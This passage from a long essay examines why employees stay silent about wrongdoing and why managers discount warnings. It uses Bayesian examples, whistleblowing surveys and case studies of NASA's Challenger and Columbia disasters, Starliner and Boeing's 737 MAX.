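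A manager whose prior is too low may never find out, because dismissing a complaint without an inquiry produces no finding of misconduct, and the clean record then seems to confirm that the staff are trustworthy. A second complaint of equal strength, from someone who had not spoken to the first complainant, should raise the trusting manager's belief from 17% to about 67%. But if the manager has forgotten or discarded the first complaint and starts again from 2%, the second will raise that belief only to 17%, as will each later complaint handled the same way.

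Trust can also change the likelihood ratio. If the accused leader persuades the manager that the complainant is unstable, as in the DARVO experiments, the manager may decide that this person would probably have complained even if the leader had done nothing wrong. With a ratio of 3 instead of 10, the trusting manager's belief would rise only from 2% to about 6%.

### Why investigating needs less evidence than punishing

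Whether 17% is enough to act on depends on what the action costs if the complaint is false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inquiry costs 1 unit in time and distress, and that finding and stopping real bullying saves 20 units. If p is the probability that the complaint is true, an inquiry is worthwhile when:

20 × p > 1, or p > 5%

Punishment requires a different calculation. If dismissing an innocent team leader is nine times as bad as leaving a guilty one in the job, dismissal is justified only when:

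p > 9 × (1 − p), or p > 90%

At 17% and 71%, both managers should investigate, and neither should fire anyone yet. The trusting manager's mistake is to drop the complaint because it is probably false. Ordinary trust can't justify that decision, because to end up below 5% after this complaint, the manager would have needed a prior of about 0.5%, or one bully in every 200 team leaders.

The 5% threshold depends on the kind of inquiry. A formal inquiry needs more evidence because it can damage an innocent person's reputation. A manager can first make an easy, discreet check, such as finding out how many people have asked to leave the team. That check might be worth making at 2%, and its result would show whether a formal inquiry is justified.

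### Why commitment can also make people report

Caring about a cause can give people a reason to speak up. Researchers who study government use the term "public service motivation" for the wish to serve the public and the wider community. Brewer and Selden studied whistleblowers in the United States federal government using archived survey data and found that concern for the public interest motivated them. The whistleblowers also performed well and reported high job satisfaction and commitment. These findings contradict the common picture of whistleblowers as disgruntled employees.

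Later work on the Merit Principles Survey of federal employees suggests the same. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that, in an analysis of more than 42,000 responses, moral concerns mattered more to whistleblowing decisions than fear of reprisal or employees' feelings about their employer. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* (Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) used 42,020 responses from the survey's 2010 edition. It found that willingness to report wrongdoing had a correlation of about 0.2 with both public service motivation and the belief that one's organization protects people from reprisals. Each factor by itself would account for less than 5% of the variation in willingness to report.

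Part of the link with motivation may come from how the questions were worded. Latan and colleagues measured motivation with five statements, one of which describes a person who is "not afraid to go to bat for the rights of others" despite ridicule. That is close to a description of speaking up, so people who agree with it will naturally say they would report wrongdoing. Another statement is about making enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency, which could just as well describe someone who keeps quiet to protect it. Latan and colleagues also measured reporting by what people said they would do, and many people who expect to speak up may not do so.

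Commitment to the public is not the same as commitment to an organization or its people, and the difference matters for charities. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies in which whistleblowing decisions tracked how people weighed fairness against loyalty. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combines 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to or trusted (d = −0.46), but more willing to report someone near their own level in the hierarchy than someone further from it (d = 0.34).

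The federal survey shows a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, average willingness to report was 4.41 when the wrongdoer was a contractor, 4.21 for an employee outside the respondent's work group and 4.04 for a coworker inside it. It was lowest, at 3.84, for the respondent's own supervisor.

A shared mission probably makes people more willing to report some problems and less willing to report others. It gives them a reason to protect the public, but it also fosters close friendships and admiration for leaders, and people are slow to report friends and leaders they admire. A committed charity worker might therefore readily report a contractor who supplies unsafe food but hesitate to report a much-loved director who bullies staff. A charity could also get more reports than a business and still believe fewer of them, because the research on motivation concerns the people who make reports,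 while the Bayesian example concerns those who receive them.

### How to compare charities with other organizations

De Bruin Cardoso argues that organizations with a reputation for goodness are particularly prone to behaving badly. Lists of scandals aren't enough to show this, because companies such as Boeing and Volkswagen have had scandals as well as charities such as Oxfam. Testing the claim requires comparing organizations that have this reputation with those that don't, which none of the studies described here does. The halo research covers only NGOs and the federal surveys only government. Latan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still unclear whether the factors behind whistleblowing in companies work the same way in public bodies and nonprofits.

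Nursing homes would be a good place to start, because charities and companies both run them and the staff do much the same work. Researchers could ask staff in each whether they had seen particular events in the past year, such as a resident left without medicine, and if so, whether anyone had reported the event, whether managers had looked into it and what had happened to the person who spoke. They would need to ask about events as well as reports, because a home with few reports may have few problems or frightened staff. They would also have to measure how strongly staff believe in the mission, since some companies have devoted staff and some charities do not.

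Researchers could isolate how managers respond to complaints by sending the same written complaint to managers in charities and in companies, then asking how likely it was to be true and what they would do next. If the halo theory is right, the charity managers should give lower probabilities and say less often that they would open an inquiry. If they gave lower probabilities but were just as likely to open an inquiry, their trust in colleagues would do little harm.

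## Why staff decide not to speak

Many complaints never reach managers. Most of the reasons employees give for keeping quiet involve either fear of a penalty or a belief that speaking up would change nothing. The penalty may be dismissal or only colder treatment at work. A manager who hears no complaints can't tell which reason is keeping employees quiet, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

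### Weighing the good against the risk

Suppose an employee speaks only when the expected good outweighs the expected cost:

chance of action × value of a fix > chance of punishment × cost of punishment + other costs

Employees also weigh the effort, the awkwardness and any harm they expect to do to friendships or to the cause. Using invented numbers again, the nurse who suspects the infusion pump values a repair at 100 units but sees only a 2% chance that a report will lead to one, so the expected benefit is 2 units. On the downside, a 20% chance of a punishment as bad as losing 40 units counts for 8, and the conversation with the manager counts for 3 whatever happens.

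| Invented numbers | Expected good | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 11 | Silence |
| No risk of punishment | 2 | 3 | Silence |
| 10% chance of action | 10 | 11 | Silence |
| Both changes | 10 | 3 | The nurse speaks |

If the hospital only protected the nurse from punishment, the nurse would still stay silent, and managers might conclude that the pumps were fine. Protection can't make the nurse speak when there is no chance of action, but a high enough chance of action can outweigh a real risk of punishment. A nurse who thought the pump could kill, and valued a repair at 1,000 units, would speak from the start. The model therefore predicts more silence about faults that look minor, as many serious faults do at first.

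### How silence spreads

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that employees form their estimates of these chances together, which would explain why whole workforces keep quiet about problems that most employees can see.

Morrison and Milliken's theory starts with managers. According to *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the paper, people tend to avoid criticism and to trust it less when it comes from subordinates. Some managers also hold unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers rarely ask for opinions, and they assume that staff who object to a planned change feel threatened by it or haven't understood it. Staff discuss their experiences with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. Top managers then mistake the silence for agreement,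 so nothing prompts them to reconsider.

Staff may be wrong to believe that their organization punishes critics. Morrison and Milliken imagine an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events and tell others, and people come to believe that the organization punishes dissent, even if the job simply went to a better candidate. A manager who has never punished anyone can therefore lead a frightened team without understanding why.

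The theory predicts more silence in organizations with many layers and in those whose top teams have long served together. Shared beliefs should also take hold faster among staff who resemble one another, stay for years and depend on each other's work. Many charities probably have staff like this, but a belief that it is safe to speak should spread among them just as fast.

### What employees told interviewers

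Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept from their superiors. All were part-time business students at a large urban university, and 30% worked in financial services. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Most often it concerned the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%) or faults in how the organization worked (35%), the category closest to a safety warning. One man at a not-for-profit organization said that staff generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process.

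| Feared result of speaking | Share | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| A negative label or image | 30% | 12 |
| Damaged relationships | 27.5% | 11 |
| No change | 25% | 10 |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | 8 |

Each reason on this list was given by only one more interviewee than the next, so the order means little. The interviewees' explanations are more informative. People who feared a label such as "troublemaker" were worried about its consequences. Milliken et al. describe how coworkers trust the person less and leave them out of discussions, the person then struggles to get cooperation, and eventually both their work and their career suffer. This can happen without any manager deciding to punish anyone, so a rule against retaliation would probably not prevent it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that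 AI workers have a similar fear for their reputations.

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. In some of these workplaces, everyone except the boss may have known about the problem.

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision whether to speak with weighing its likely outcomes, but add that frightened people tend to remember frightening examples and may overestimate the danger.

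### Rules that nobody states

Some people keep quiet without weighing anything. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to examine beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a process personally.
- People should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
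- People should not go over the boss's head.
- People should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Someone who follows these rules may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A promise of protection does not address that feeling.

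The rule about solid data is especially bad for early warnings. The nurse has three odd readings, which are enough to justify testing the pump but not to prove a fault. If the nurse waits for proof, a patient may be injured first. A manager who wants to hear about hazards early probably has to tell staff outright that they are welcome to raise concerns they can't yet prove.

### Why a low count of reports is hard to read

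Amy Edmondson, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors, but a study published in 1996 found more errors in the better-led teams. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, counting those that harmed a patient or could have. The error rate correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and at 0.76 with ratings of the unit's performance.

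The most likely explanation is that staff on the better-led units hid fewer errors. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. In a sample of eight, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be chance. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by openness, and the ranking nearly matched the order of their error rates. In a more punitive unit, one nurse recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. The open units had what Edmondson calls psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit mistakes and raise concerns without humiliation or punishment.

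The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that staff report. Ten reports a year could come from 20 problems of which staff report half, or from 200 of which they report one in 20. An empty complaints file is therefore poor evidence of a healthy organization, as Edmondson's study illustrates. Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate real errors from detected ones, so it does not show that open units are safer.

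### How many employees report what they see

Surveys that ask employees both what they saw and what they reported avoid part of this difficulty. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* describes a large Gallup survey of American employees. The Institute of Business Ethics runs an international survey. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit that surveys employees of businesses. Its newest American figures, from 2023, appear in *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025).

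| Survey | Sample | Knew of misconduct | Of these, reported it | Of those who reported, felt retaliation | Silent witnesses as a share of all employees (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp (Gallup), US, 2024 | 21,543 | 23% | 43% | not given | 13% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | over 12,000 | 25% | 64% | 46% | 9% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 42 countries, 2022–23 | 75,495 | 65% | 72% | 46% | about 18% |
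| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2023 | over 2,800 | 46% | 64% | 49% | 17% |

The retaliation figure for the 16-country survey comes from IFSC News' *4 in 10 workplace whistleblowers have experienced retaliation* (2024), which gives 41% for Ireland.

Estimates of how much misconduct employees see vary widely between surveys, and even the two American figures differ by a factor of two. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative counts 26 specific types of misconduct, and such a list probably reminds people of events that a general question would not. The estimates of silence are closer together. They imply that in an organization of 1,000 people, between 90 and 180 knew of misconduct in the past year and did not report it.

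People overestimate how likely they are to report misconduct. In a 2020 Gallup survey, nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behavior if they saw it (Wetherell and Pendell, *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*). A newer poll of more than 1,000 Americans, Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), calls for the same caution because it also asked people to predict their own behavior, and 33% said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting. Outten & Golden is also a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

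In the Gallup survey, 22% of the witnesses who kept quiet said they did so because they thought nobody would act, and 20% because they feared retaliation. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34% gave each reason. In the 2003 interviews, ten people cited futility and nine cited fear of retaliation. Some respondents may say "nothing would change" because it sounds better than "I was afraid", so these figures may somewhat overstate futility. Even so, an employer who addresses only fear will probably leave many staff silent.

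Senior people are more likely to speak up, but by less than one might expect. In the Gallup survey, 55% of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behavior reported it, compared with 39% of other employees. That fits three studies described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, which trace silence partly to a sense of powerlessness. Yet in a survey of 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories by the accounting firm EY, 43% of board members had withheld a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members may hear about more misconduct. Among respondents who had used a whistleblowing hotline, 54% said they had felt pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024).

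### Why the retaliation figures are uncertain

These surveys suggest that nearly half of the people who report misconduct suffer for it, though they count a very broad range of harms. The Institute of Business Ethics figure covers "personal disadvantage or retaliation", according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*. In an earlier American survey, described in IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), retaliation ranged from snubs by fellow employees to pay cuts.

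Respondents also have to guess at other people's motives, as with the missed promotion. A fair test would compare respondents who had reported something with similar employees who had not. If 30% of the employees who had not reported also felt snubbed or passed over in a typical year, a 46% rate among those who had would suggest about 16 percentage points of extra harm. The published figures don't include this comparison.

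Other errors lead surveys to undercount retaliation. An employee may never learn that a manager crossed their name off a shortlist. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveyed only people who worked at least 20 hours a week, so it missed anyone who had lost a job for reporting and had not yet found another.

Trends are even harder to read. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reports that the American retaliation rate doubled from 22% in 2013 to 44%. Employers may have become more vindictive, but the organization has since changed its questions about retaliation and has used different vendors to collect the data over the years. This uncertainty may not matter much for predicting silence, because a mistaken belief that critics get punished deters people as much as a correct one.

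### What a mission adds

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. People who work for a cause may have three further reasons to keep quiet. All three are plausible, but none of the interviews or surveys above measured them directly.

One reason staff stay silent is the fear that critics will use what they report against the cause. An aid worker who finds that a program is losing money may worry that hostile politicians will use the story to cut all foreign aid. Protecting the aid worker's job doesn't address this worry, because the feared harm is to the cause. The fear should deter staff more from writing to a regulator than from talking to a manager. But emails can leak, so it could also lead staff to raise problems only in conversation, which leaves no record that anyone was warned.

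Guilt towards beneficiaries could work similarly. If a report closes a clinic for three months, its patients lose care at once, while the benefits of reform come later and may go to other people. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Milliken et al., in which eight interviewees feared harming someone else, but the examples given are of harm to bosses and coworkers.

Staff whose professional identity is tied to one employer would lose more if they were punished for speaking. Someone who has spent 15 years at the only organization treating a rare disease would lose a vocation as well as a salary. Researchers have measured fear of losing a job, which is different from fear of losing a vocation.

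People who believe in a mission also place more value on a fix, and there is some evidence that this affects reporting. In the survey of American federal employees, those with more public service motivation were slightly more willing to report wrongdoing. How much this helps depends on how likely managers are to act. If commitment to patients doubled the value the nurse places on a fix, the expected good would rise only from 2 to 4 when the chance of action is 2%, still far below the 11 the nurse expects to lose by speaking. At a 10% chance of action, it would rise from 10 to 20, and the nurse would speak despite the risk of punishment.

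## How engineers' warnings were overruled at NASA and Boeing

On the evening of January 27, 1986, a group of engineers in Utah told their managers that the space shuttle Challenger should not fly the next morning. For about two hours they seemed to have won, but then their company reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces testimony from both sides, so readers can follow the warning almost hour by hour.

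### What the engineers knew about cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring into a narrow gap within a fraction of a second. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed. But a test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Ray's branch chief then sent two memos with similar objections, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to them. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

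Hot gas had already burned an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. After a January 1985 launch with the O-rings at about 53°F, engineers found thick black soot between the two rings. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that a joint failure could kill people, and asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. Thiokol set one up in August. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with the team, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

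Cold mattered because it stiffens rubber, and stiff rubber moves slowly. Boisjoly compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol estimated that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that. A cold first ring might fail so late that the second could no longer take over.

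### How Thiokol reversed its advice

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Ebeling called the engineers together that afternoon, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked NASA for a conference call. McDonald told Ebeling that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

NASA managers understood Thiokol's message differently from the start. On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects at Marshall, heard Thiokol recommending a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program, but Reinartz decided against it.

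The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Lund recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that NASA had no temperature rule for the joint and that Thiokol was inventing one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Boisjoly was pressed to quantify the danger and could not. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

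Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. According to the Rogers Commission, McDonald testified that Thiokol ["was directed to reassess"] its data, while Mulloy denied that NASA had directed anything. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

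Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could lose far more rubber than any had lost so far and still seal, and that the second ring would be in position to seal if the first failed. When the call resumed, a Thiokol vice president, Joseph Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly later explained that he had already made his case and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide. His reasoning resembles the unstated rule against going over the boss's head that Detert and Edmondson found in ordinary companies.

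Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had resolved it. Mulloy later maintained that the issue was for the booster project to handle because the launch would not break any launch rule. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, the head of the Kennedy Space Center, and Jesse Moore, the NASA official at the top of the launch chain, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that with this information "we wouldn't have launched".

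### The reversed burden of proof

In an ordinary review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night the engineers found themselves having to convince NASA that they were not. Lund told the commission that Thiokol "got ourselves in the thought process" of looking for proof that the motor would fail, and could not find any. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no one could have found it. The evidence could never show that a leak was certain to destroy a shuttle, because rings had leaked before without doing so.

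When evidence is too weak for either side to prove its case, the side without the burden of proof prevails. A rough calculation shows that this should be the side that wants to delay the launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for warmer weather. If warmth would remove the danger, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a loss from cold exceeds 1 in 1,000. The engineers could surely have argued that the risk was that high, but they could not show that failure was likely, which is closer to what their listeners wanted.

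The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad, though the ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a concern, not an objection. The Rogers Commission found that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but criticized NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

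The engineers did have better evidence than they used. The discussion that night compared only the flights on which gas had damaged a ring, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Adding the undamaged flights changes the picture:

| Ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with ring damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |

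If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was picked after seeing the data. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the comparison. The omission would have mattered much less if the burden of proof had stayed where it normally lay, because the engineers would not have needed a strong case to keep the shuttle on the ground.

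### Why the managers thought the risk was acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster believing it was a typical case of misconduct, in which managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind after reading the original documents and finding that NASA had a clear procedure for decisions and consistently followed it. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concluded that the managers had made a mistake in good faith, through a process she called the normalization of deviance. In this process, people encounter something the design did not allow for, study it, find a reason to accept it and carry on. When nothing bad happens, they come to regard it as normal and judge the next surprise against that new standard.

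The O-rings fit this description closely. The designers had expected no burning. By 1984 Marshall was telling reviewers that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. It also said that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, one ring lost 0.171 inches. Engineers blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure and raised the pressure, and the flights continued. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

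Repeated success was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, and Feynman called relying on it "a kind of Russian roulette". A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failure on each flight would still have about an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss (0.9^24).

Even the people who opposed the launch had taken part in this. In December 1985 McDonald signed a letter asking NASA to close its file on the O-ring problem, although Thiokol had not solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, told the commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it". This is hard to reconcile with a story of honest engineers and reckless managers, and it supports Vaughan's account.

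NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but the Rogers Commission found that the information never got there. An 18-page analysis of the cold launch of January 1985 identified low temperature as a concern, but it was reduced to a single chart for the top review, and the chart did not mention temperature. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains that Vaughan calls this kind of loss "structural secrecy", meaning that information disappears between the layers of an organization without anyone hiding it. Structural secrecy may explain the chart's omission, but it less easily explains why one manager imposed a launch constraint, waived it six times and did not pass it on. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

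NASA was also under pressure to fly more often. It flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986, which the Rogers Commission thought it could not have managed. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for this particular launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) was blunter about the general pressure, finding that the drive towards 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe operations and accepting that Congress had helped to create that pressure.

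The House committee also disagreed with the commission about communication. It agreed that Marshall should have passed on the warning of January 27, but found that managers at every level had already received information about the faulty joint, including a detailed briefing at headquarters in August 1985. None of them suggested grounding the fleet. On this view, the information reached managers but the organization failed to act on it, so a better reporting channel would have achieved little.

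These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Pressure to fly gives people a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation of a burnt O-ring, and normalization explains why they do not feel they are gambling. However, the accounts point to different remedies. Replacing or punishing managers might help if they knowingly took the risk, but if they sincerely thought the O-rings were safe, their replacements would probably have come to think so too.

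### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA replaced the joint and several managers, but 17 years later it lost another shuttle in a very similar way. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on re-entry two weeks later, and another crew of seven died.

The shuttle's designers considered foam loss dangerous because even a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*. But Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* notes that debris had damaged the shuttle on 79 of 113 flights, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. Three months before the foam strike that destroyed Columbia, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. For the first time, managers chose not to classify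 such a loss as an in-flight anomaly. They assigned someone to look into it but set the deadline after the next launch.

This time some engineers wanted evidence before making any recommendation. The board counted three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, made the first request. He asked the launch manager, Wayne Hale, about using secret military cameras, according to a NASA teaching case (NASA, 2011). Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer at the Johnson Space Center, sent another request through the engineering department, and a contractor's manager made the third.

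Defense Department staff had started work when NASA withdrew the request on January 22. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, had asked who needed the pictures and found nobody with a formal requirement for them. She told reporters that she had spent much of that day trying to trace the request and had learned nothing (The New York Times, 2003). Her account is believable, since Rocha's request had gone through the engineering hierarchy and not the mission's chain of command. The engineers were left worse off than Boisjoly had been, because they had to show that the wing might be badly damaged before anyone would take the photographs that could show the damage.

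Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and cited the posters around NASA that urged staff to speak up about safety, but he never sent it. He also kept quiet at a meeting that Ham chaired because he felt too junior to challenge her, and later told ABC television that he regretted his silence. According to Spaceflight Now, Boeing engineers working for NASA had used test data from much smaller pieces of debris to conclude that the strike did not endanger the flight.

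Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but possible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough. It concluded that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam" (quoted in Spaceflight Now).

NASA was again working under schedule pressure. It had promised to finish a core section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the schedule had no spare days left. The board's report combines this history with the normalization of deviance, but it is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter.

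### What NASA changed and whether it worked

After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office at headquarters and a confidential reporting system for its own staff, similar to the one it already ran for civil aviation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore expected to find a vigorous safety organization, but it found that managers and engineers had been overconfident and bureaucratic, and that the safety culture was "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a stronger one.

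The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which had to be met before the shuttle could fly again. The most important for internal reports was an independent technical authority, which would verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and oversee any waiver of a technical requirement, according to Spaceflight Now. Mulloy had been able to waive a constraint on a project he was also responsible for keeping on time. Under the new arrangement, an engineer who wasn't responsible for the schedule would make that decision.

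A dispute over sending a new crew to the space station soon showed why the board wanted this. Specialists had objected, and senior managers had to step in. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that "the system did not take care of this problem itself". Gehman wanted a process that would still work after cost and schedule pressures returned.

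The later evidence is mixed. In 2005 some members of the panel that monitored NASA's reforms complained that when requirements proved hard to meet, the agency had turned them into goals. In a passage published by SpaceRef, they warned that everyone learns from this "that nothing is mandatory". A large piece of foam broke off the next shuttle to fly. It missed the shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet again.

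The reforms NASA made after Columbia faced their clearest test in June 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both formally recorded that the next shuttle was not ready to launch because of the risk from foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. Both accepted the decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely. NASA had still gone ahead against its engineers' advice, but the person with the final say had heard the objection directly and taken responsibility for rejecting it, neither of which had happened in 1986. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew, but 22 safe flights after Columbia are too few to show that the reforms were the reason, just as 24 safe flights before Challenger had not shown that the O-rings were sound.

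In 2024 NASA sent two astronauts to the space station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Its thrusters malfunctioned, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft the following March. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, released an investigation and said its most troubling finding was about "decision-making and leadership", not hardware, according to Scientific American. Isaacman said NASA should have declared a serious mishap from the start, and that it failed to do so partly because of internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on track (ClickOrlando, 2026). Boeing responded that the report would reinforce improvements already under way (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA's reluctance to classify the event correctly resembles its handling of the 2002 foam strike, and it occurred even though technical authorities were in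 place.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's airliner business exists to make a profit, so it offers a comparison with NASA. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor misreported the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

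After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that it had found several internal warnings at Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but Boeing did not change the design.

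The committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Anyone who drew attention to MCAS therefore threatened a central selling point. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that the company had made mistakes.

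In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers were making errors and that Boeing should stop the production line. Pierson later testified that when he said the armed forces would stop work in such conditions, he was told that the military is not a profit-making organization. Production continued, although the warning was clear and went to the right person. Investigators traced the crashes to MCAS and not to the factory, so the problems he reported may have had nothing to do with them.

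American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration delegate part of its safety work to Boeing employees. These employees were among the people best placed to object, but some had reason to be careful. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

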